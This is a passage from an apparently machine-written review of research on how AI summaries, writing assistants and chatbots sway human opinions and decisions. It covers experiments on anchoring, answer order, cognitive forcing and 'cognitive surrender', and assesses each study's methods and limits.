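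A summary of benefits still raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and a summary of harms lowered them by 0.40, relative to people who saw no summary. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who read the benefits summary would be more favourable than a random person who read no summary about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect. The effect on any one reader is small, but it could matter when millions of people read the same summary.

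Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy views. The researchers attribute the stronger effect to anchoring. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence. Summaries of benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the topic.

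The experiment was artificial in ways that probably matter. Participants had not chosen to search for the topic, the links did not work, and the questions came straight after the reading. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, whereas a real Overview may mention both sides. No group read a summary labelled as a journalist's work, so the result is as much evidence about slanted summaries in general as about AI.

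People can also adopt plain errors. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared three ways of searching for answers to yes-or-no health questions: a list of ten links, a page with an AI Overview and a chat assistant. Participants gave fewer correct answers when the Overview contained a wrong one. The paper notes that earlier studies had found the same with featured snippets, the short extracts Google showed above its links for years before it introduced AI Overviews. The harm came from displaying a wrong answer prominently, which can happen without an AI Overview.

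The danger is greater when people skip the original material. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy while it was reliable. The researchers then replaced it, without telling them, with one that gave wrong answers. When participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20 per cent, even though they had the video and could have checked. But they had asked the assistant directly, so the study is more about people believing an AI they consult than about AI filtering information in the background.

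### Assistants built to take a side

Writing assistants intervene later than search summaries, when someone already has a topic and has started writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment on whether these assistants can change opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a discussion post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the assistant generated a continuation, which began to appear in grey shortly afterwards. The writer could accept it word by word or ignore it.

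The pause matters because people often stop typing to look for the next thing to say, and the assistant supplied a candidate at just that moment. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people then spend less effort drawing ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ones an AI suggests. A writer who does this may deliberate hard, but about an argument the AI picked.

Writers whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side in any given sentence. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Fast writers moved further towards the assistant's side, which suggests that some accepted suggestions to get the task done, but people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also moved towards it.

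The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few participants noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 per cent of people who already shared the assistant's opinion and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

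The study had two notable weaknesses. The researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not track how any one person changed. The control group had no assistant rather than a neutral one, so the study could not separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having help. Help alone, though, can't explain why the two assistants pushed people in opposite directions.

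Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that it had 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, people who were given suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people with the assistant who never accepted a suggestion.

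The second experiment added a baseline by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone who began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view" might see an ending that called it cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the AI's, while people without it did not shift.

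The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team was surprised that the advance warning failed, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. She suspects that a warning may have to appear next to each suggestion as the person writes.

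One result from the first experiment fits poorly with the System 0 proposal. A separate group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and had no suggestions while they wrote. Reading the list changed opinions less than the suggestions did. If AI influenced people mainly by coming first, the list should have had at least as much effect, because the suggestions appeared only mid-sentence. Writing with the AI seems to matter more than seeing its arguments first. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. Her experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

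All these assistants had instructions to strongly favour one side, so the results show what a company or government could do with such a tool, not what an ordinary email program does now. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. A current model would write more convincing suggestions, but people have also had more practice at ignoring them, and it isn't clear which change would matter more.

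### Suggested replies, ghostwriters and similar stories

Ganapini and colleagues cite three other studies of AI and writing as evidence that AI's output merges with people's own thinking. The studies support that conclusion less well than Ganapini and colleagues suggest.

Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people talk through a messaging app, some of them with suggested replies like those on phones. The suggestions sped up the conversations and made their language more positive. Partners also came to see each other as closer and more cooperative, but people thought less of anyone they suspected of using the suggestions. Ganapini and colleagues cite the paper for the claims that users of AI email suggestions found it increasingly hard to tell the suggested language from their own phrasing, and that their vocabulary became less varied over time. Neither claim is among the paper's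 main results, which concern short chats rather than emails.

The "AI ghostwriter effect" comes from two small studies by Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024), with 30 and 96 participants. People did not consider themselves the owners of text that an AI had written for them, yet they tended not to credit the AI in public. The more influence they had over the text, the more it felt like theirs. Ganapini and colleagues report the central finding correctly but count it as a sign that people absorb AI output without reflecting on it. It looks more like evidence of the opposite, because their own definition of System 0 says that people experience the AI's output as their own, and these participants did not, even when they left the AI uncredited.

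Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) offered some writers ideas from GPT-4 before they wrote very short stories, then had other people judge the results. The judges found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike than the stories by people who had worked alone. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help but couldn't have noticed this loss of variety without comparing many stories.

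Ganapini and colleagues describe this result fairly, though the judges' view was more favourable than "more technically polished" suggests. They explain the result by saying that everyone's System 0 has learned from similar data and so pushes everyone in the same direction. The shared data may well be the cause, but this explanation works without treating System 0 as a layer of the mind. Students who all took their plots from the same book would also write similar stories. Developers can also do something about the similarity. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more or less alike depending on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

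### What people notice

Adaptive invisibility, the proposal's term for influence that blends into routine, conflates three things a person might fail to notice: that an AI is involved, that it favours one side, and that it has changed their mind. The writing experiments are good evidence that people miss the last two. Most people didn't notice the slant, and most denied that the assistant had affected their argument. But they all knew they were using an assistant, because its suggestions appeared in grey on the screen.

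For search, the best evidence on noticing comes from Agarwal and Sen. At the end of the study, they asked participants whether anything about their searches had changed, and over 95 per cent of those whose Overviews had disappeared said no or were unsure. People had apparently paid so little attention to the summaries that they didn't miss them, although the summaries had a large effect on whether they clicked. But people do resist AI when it noticeably changes their routine. For a third group, the extension replaced ordinary Google searches with AI Mode, a conversational search page that runs on Google's Gemini model. Many removed the extension, and many installed other software to get around it.

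Hiding an AI's involvement might not increase its influence, because some of that influence may come from AI's reputation. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said that it lacked expertise. In the search experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, people who trusted AI were generally swayed more. But people who know that an AI is involved can also discount what it tells them, which they couldn't do if it were hidden. An experiment could separate these effects by showing people the same slanted text with an AI label, a human author's name or no label.

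Some people already read AI's wording without any label, in text that others wrote with its help. Unlike the writers, these readers can't ignore the AI's grey suggestions or switch the assistant off. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this problem, treating distortion as a change in how readers see a writer and the writer's opinions.

The evidence for influence is therefore strongest where people have already started to think. A summary can change which sources they open and, if it is slanted, what they believe. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence can change the argument they are writing. None of these experiments covers the case System 0 is named for, in which software chooses what people see before they have any question in mind. Agarwal and Sen came closest to the right method, because they altered real searches for two weeks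 without participants noticing, but they measured clicks and satisfaction, not beliefs. A proper test would apply their method to a news feed and measure what people came to believe about subjects they never searched for.

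## Whether it matters that the AI answers first

The most direct way to test whether it matters that the AI answers first is to keep the case and the AI's advice the same and vary only when people see the advice. People can't judge the same case afresh twice, so researchers usually assign different people at random to one of two orders and compare their final decisions. In the AI-first order, people see the AI's answer along with the case. In the human-first order, they record their own answer, then see the AI's and can revise.

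If people anchor on the first answer they have, the order should affect their final decisions, even though both groups end up with the same information. People who see the AI's answer first should stay close to it. People who answer first should anchor on their own answer, so the AI should move them less. Seeing the AI first should therefore help people when it is right and harm them when it is wrong.

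The same pattern could have other causes. People who already have an answer may look less carefully at the evidence, and people who have written an answer down may not want to contradict themselves. A difference between the two orders is evidence that timing matters, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Radiologists and doctors

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that showed its confidence in each finding and marked those at 60 per cent or more with a red flag. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it.

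Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91 per cent of findings in the AI-first group and 89 per cent in the human-first group. Both figures are high because most dogs had few of the 33 findings, which left little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the human-first group 65 per cent. To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers compared findings just above and below the cut-off for flags. The AI's confidence hardly differs between a finding at 59 per cent and one at 61 per cent, but only the second gets a flag. They estimated that a flag raised the chance of a radiologist reporting a finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group.

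Order made almost no difference for flagged findings that needed immediate care, which the two groups reported 67 and 65 per cent of the time. They reported less serious ones 76 and 65 per cent of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the serious findings and relied less on the flags. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and all these estimates are rough because the study had 19 participants.

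*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American doctors on written cases based on real patients. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they saw it. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 per cent, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would matter most to a patient.

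But the two groups got different advice. Doctors in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and those answers influenced its analysis even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of human-first cases, compared with 3 per cent of AI-first cases. A second opinion that repeats the first is less useful, which may be why the AI-first doctors did better. Designers could prevent this influence by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

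### When the early advice is wrong

In both of those studies, the AI working alone was more accurate than the people it helped. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) studied a less reliable AI in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people from Spain to read witness testimony about three defendants and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the verdict that the testimony supported for two defendants and the opposite verdict for the third. The AI-first group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement. The human-first group did this in reverse order.

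On the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the human-first group judged correctly, compared with 36.8 per cent of the AI-first group. On the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1 per cent of the human-first group got both right, compared with 63.2 per cent of the AI-first group. The human-first group gave these judgements before seeing any advice, so although the pattern fits what anchoring predicts, the figures compare people with and without the AI's influence and do not yet compare the two orders.

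It is fairer to compare the verdicts that both groups gave after seeing the AI's assessment. On the misleading case, 43.2 per cent of the human-first group and 34.2 per cent of the AI-first group were right, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who had judged the case correctly on their own therefore changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's verdict outright. The other 67 who got the case wrong must have chosen "medium", the only other wrong answer, which suggests that they compromised between the testimony and the AI's assessment.

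A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases, clearer testimony and a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. Correct advice made no clear difference this time, perhaps because the testimony was already clear. Again, judging first did almost nothing to protect the final verdict. With the AI's assessment on the screen, 31.3 per cent of the human-first group and 29.5 per cent of the AI-first group got all three misleading cases right.

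The radiologists in the human-first group, by contrast, changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. They were experts and the people judging defendants were not, but the procedures also differed. The people judging defendants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment on the screen, whereas the radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they went back and changed them. Whether the default is the AI's answer or the person's may matter as much as which comes first.

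Whether the AI-first order is better also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that, compared with the human-first order, seeing the AI first raises accuracy by *g* points on cases where the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points on cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall effect is:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is positive when *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

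Fogliato and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation, for findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was right, the AI-first group was 96 per cent accurate and the human-first group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore gained 2 points when the AI was right (*g*) and lost 4 when it was wrong (*l*), so the AI-first order is better if the AI is right more than 4/6, or 67 per cent, of the time. The Mars system was right on 94 per cent of all findings, so we would expect the AI-first group to be slightly more accurate overall, and it was, at 91 per cent against 90. These differences are within the margin of error, so the threshold is only an illustration.

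The AI's accuracy explains part of the disagreement between studies. Early advice did no measurable harm overall in the two studies with a strong AI, but it hurt people's own judgements when Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong. As models improve, the calculation increasingly favours showing their answers first. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and a hospital may care more about a rare fatal mistake than about average accuracy. People may also become less alert as errors become rarer, in which case *l* would rise along with *p*.

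### Summaries before reviews, and help with longer tasks

Online shops now put AI summaries above customer reviews, so many shoppers read the summary first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters, in a study of 278 Americans and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make them clearly favourable or unfavourable.

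The AI summary moved attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after. People seem to rely less on a summary once they have read some of the reviews themselves. A general tendency to give more weight to whatever comes first wouldn't explain this, because the reviews had a similar effect in either position. Relying less on the summary at that point is sensible in one way, because the reviews are the original evidence. But a real Amazon summary draws on far more than four reviews, so a shopper who lets a few vivid complaints outweigh it may be making a mistake.

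All these tasks end in a verdict or a rating. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a more open-ended task. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had seven documents of varying reliability. Some could also question a chatbot based on GPT-4o about the documents, during the first third of the session, the last third or all of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments found in the documents.

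| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best, and people who got it late did worst. With 30 minutes, those who started alone did better. The overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that early help loses its advantage when people have more time than that early help does harm.

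Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Among people who started alone, those given 30 minutes made about two more such arguments than those given 10. Among people who had the chatbot only at the beginning, the extra time added just 0.28, even though they spent the last 20 minutes working without it. They apparently kept to the arguments they started with. This is some of the best evidence for the System 0 claim that early AI output limits what people go on to think about, although these participants had asked for the output.

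Late access also had an advantage when people were given 30 minutes. Those who consulted the chatbot at the end wrote more balanced essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of the people with late access had argued only against the offer, and after consulting the chatbot they added an average of about two arguments in favour of the offer.

### Discounting good advice

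Deciding first is a disadvantage when the first decision is wrong. The human-first radiologists kept nearly all the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They called its advice useful on 17 per cent of the X-rays, compared with 36 per cent in the AI-first group. The difference could be due to chance in such a small study, but it fits their reluctance to revise their diagnoses.

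Researchers measure how far people follow advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this with business forecasts, using advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The standard measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 coats, an AI forecasts 300, and the manager settles on 230. The weight of advice is (230 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the AI, 0.5 means the manager averaged the two forecasts, and 1 means the manager adopted the AI's forecast. A negative weight means the manager moved away from the advice. Opinions have no natural scale, so they need a different measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore separates people who switch sides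 from people who only become more or less sure.

A low weight is not always a mistake. If the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated, and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight to give the AI is:

*H*² ÷ (*H*² + *A*²)

Here *H* and *A* are the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors. If the manager is usually off by 20 coats and the AI by 10, the best weight for the AI's advice is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, so a manager who gives it 0.3 relies on it too little. If the manager is usually off by 10 and the AI by 20, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.3 is slightly too much.

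People may discount advice that comes after they have formed a belief, whether it comes from a human or an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data from Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, who had participants state a belief, read advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and state their belief again. Participants changed their minds by similar amounts under either label.

Researchers can't use the weight of advice to compare the two orders, because calculating it requires a first estimate, and people who see the AI's answer first never give one. They have to compare how often each group ends up agreeing with the AI, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Asking for a first estimate may also make people more attached to it. If so, experiments that report a low weight of advice underestimate how much AI influences people who read its answer before forming their own.

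### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave good advice on three-quarters of the questions and misidentified the ingredient on the rest. One design made participants answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

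When the AI was wrong, 27 per cent of answers identified the right ingredient with cognitive forcing, compared with 8 per cent when the advice appeared immediately. People with no AI scored 49 per cent on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to immediate advice. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent), while people with no AI scored 42 per cent. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people scored about 67 per cent with forcing and 72 per cent without it. Compared with forcing, immediate advice therefore gained 5 points when the AI was right and lost 19 when it was wrong, which gives a threshold of 19/24, or 79 per cent, under the earlier formula. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and immediate advice would have produced higher overall accuracy than forcing only if that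 figure had been above 79 per cent.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs. Waiting half a minute seemed to work about as well as committing to an answer, so a written commitment may not be necessary if people have time to form a view. But each design had few participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The paper is often cited for two drawbacks of cognitive forcing, but its evidence for both is more mixed than summaries suggest. The first is that users dislike it. They found the forcing designs more complex, but trusted them only slightly less and were only slightly less willing to use them, and both of these differences could be due to chance. A clearer sign of a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The second drawback is that forcing mainly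 helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This was true for the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement. But forcing also helped people low in the trait spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, raising their accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent, compared with 8 to 29 per cent among people high in it.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk, especially among people low in need for cognition. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), forcing may even increase automation bias in some settings. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) let people request a second opinion on the AI's advice. Those who did followed bad advice less often without rejecting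 more good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have been more careful to begin with.

AI tools now often present a plan before carrying out a task, which gives designers another chance to make users think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Before reading the AI's draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both sets of questions was no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably pick the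 less effective one.

Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may be more willing than consumers to accept this kind of friction. The two studies of professionals gave mixed results. The human-first radiologists gave the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group, although they took no longer over each X-ray. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95 per cent of the doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. The radiologists' AI showed them only flags and percentages after they had finished, whereas the doctors' AI commented on their reasoning and answered questions. People may be more willing to think first if they then get a useful reply.

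## Accepting an AI answer without checking it

In the experiments on order, researchers controlled when people saw the AI's answer, but outside the laboratory people mostly decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot and whether to check its reply. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, the Wharton researchers who call AI "System 3", study those two decisions. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny.

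### System 3 and the routes to an answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that dual-process theories assume all thinking happens inside the brain, and that this no longer describes how people reach decisions. Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, which they define as external (it runs on computers outside the nervous system), automated, data-driven (its output reflects its training data, including the gaps and biases) and dynamic (it responds to its user in real time).

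This definition covers recommendation algorithms and navigation apps as well as chatbots, so it includes most of what the Milan group calls System 0. The two theories differ mainly in the AI's role. System 0 shapes information before a person starts thinking about it, while System 3 mostly supplies reasoning that a person can use alongside their own or instead of it.

Shaw and Nave describe several routes from a question to an answer. Someone given the bat-and-ball puzzle may answer 10 cents on intuition, or have doubts and work out that the answer is 5 cents. A chatbot makes three more routes possible. In offloading, the person keeps reasoning and uses the AI for part of the job, such as checking the algebra. In surrender, the person glances at the puzzle, asks the chatbot and gives its answer without deliberating. On autopilot, the AI's output becomes the response without any thought from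 the person. People can also mix routes, for example by verifying an answer before adopting it. Shaw and Nave suggest that long use of AI could gradually change people's intuitions.

Autopilot is the least convincing of these routes. If the machine acts without the question ever reaching the person, there is no human reasoning to explain. Shaw and Nave cite the 2024 System 0 article for this route, but System 0 is supposed to feed intuition and deliberation, not bypass them. Their experiments also did not isolate autopilot, because participants always had to type an answer themselves.

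### Offloading, deference, surrender and automation bias

Shaw and Nave say that surrender differs from both offloading and automation bias, but their critics say it is just epistemic deference. For example, a nurse in a hospital with an AI assistant might have to give a drug to a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the right amount is 300 milligrams.

| | What the nurse does | What defines it |
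|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Looks up the rule, has the AI multiply 15 by 20, and sees that 300 is plausible | The nurse chooses the method and stays in charge |
| Epistemic deference | Asks for the dose and accepts it because the hospital found the AI more accurate than its staff | The nurse accepts the answer because of its source |
| Cognitive surrender | Asks for the dose and gives it, without considering whether the figure or the AI is reliable | The nurse applies little or no scrutiny |
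| Automation bias | Gives 3,000 milligrams because the AI shows that figure, although the label on the bottle states a lower maximum | The nurse makes an error by following the AI |

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The nurse would make an error of omission by overlooking an allergy in the child's notes because the AI gave no warning. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

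The four terms overlap because they describe different things. Surrender describes how little a person scrutinises an answer, deference describes why they accept it, and automation bias describes whether they end up making an error. A nurse who accepts a correct dose from the AI without scrutiny surrenders but makes no error, while a nurse who examines a wrong dose carefully and still finds it convincing makes an error without surrendering. An experimenter who sees only that someone gave the AI's wrong answer can't tell how carefully they examined it or why they accepted it.

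In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave illustrates offloading with a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes handing over a narrow task from giving up control of the whole problem. A calculator is a clear case of offloading because it can do only narrow tasks. A chatbot can take on a narrow task or the whole problem, so whether someone is offloading or surrendering depends on what they do with the reply.

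Nave adds that people who surrender don't recognise that they have handed over the decision. The experiments did not establish this. They measured people's answers and confidence, and everyone who consulted the chatbot had chosen to open it.

### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page and could ask it anything, as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. Across the three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at the puzzles.

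The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

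In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People with the limit consulted the AI about as often as the others and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. The limit had a clearer effect on people who rejected a wrong answer, fewer of whom then found the right one.

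Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right when its advice was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI protects people from time pressure. But across all the experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no AI and when the AI was correct. Correct advice raised people's scores under pressure, but this comparison gives no sign that it made them less sensitive to the time limit.

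The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

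| Puzzles answered correctly (per cent) | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The rewards and feedback improved accuracy in every column, including on the puzzle that people solved without AI, but they did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the control group and 18.7 points in the rewarded group. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so this difference could be due to chance. But a larger drop in the rewarded group would make sense, because people who try harder get more answers right on their own and so have more right answers to lose when they follow wrong advice.

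### Who surrendered most

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave compared following a wrong answer with rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Each extra standard deviation of trust more than quadrupled the odds of following the wrong answer. People who enjoy hard thinking, and people who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), were less likely to follow it. An extra standard deviation of either trait cut the odds by more than half.

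These are correlations, and two of them have other possible explanations. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported. People with higher fluid intelligence are more likely to solve such puzzles unaided, so when the chatbot gives the tempting wrong answer, it more often contradicts their own and gives them a reason to doubt it. They may therefore reject more wrong answers without being more inclined to check AI in general.

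### How much the chatbot changed

The wrong answers in these experiments were ones people often think of by themselves, so a follow rate of 79.8 per cent doesn't necessarily show that people hardly check what a chatbot tells them. In the first experiment, people working alone got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. Someone who thinks "10 cents", asks the chatbot and sees "10 cents" counts as following its advice, although they would have given the same answer without it. On De Neys's account, the chatbot's agreement would also make the person less likely to deliberate, but the follow rate can't show whether that happened.

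The randomised comparison is a better measure of influence. Shaw and Nave assigned people by chance to work alone or with the chatbot, so the two groups should have been about equally good at the puzzles. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, a drop of 14.3 points. This average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot makes no difference, the whole drop must come from the 52.8 per cent of puzzles on which they did:

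14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer on about 80 of every hundred puzzles and got about 27 more wrong than they would have alone. By this estimate, they would have been right without the chatbot in roughly a third of the cases in which they followed it, and would probably have been wrong anyway in the rest. That is still a large effect for a few lines of text, but much smaller than you would guess from how often people followed the chatbot.

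The estimate depends on the assumption about unopened chatbots. That assumption seems reasonable, because in the second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without it. But they had chosen to use it little or not at all, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

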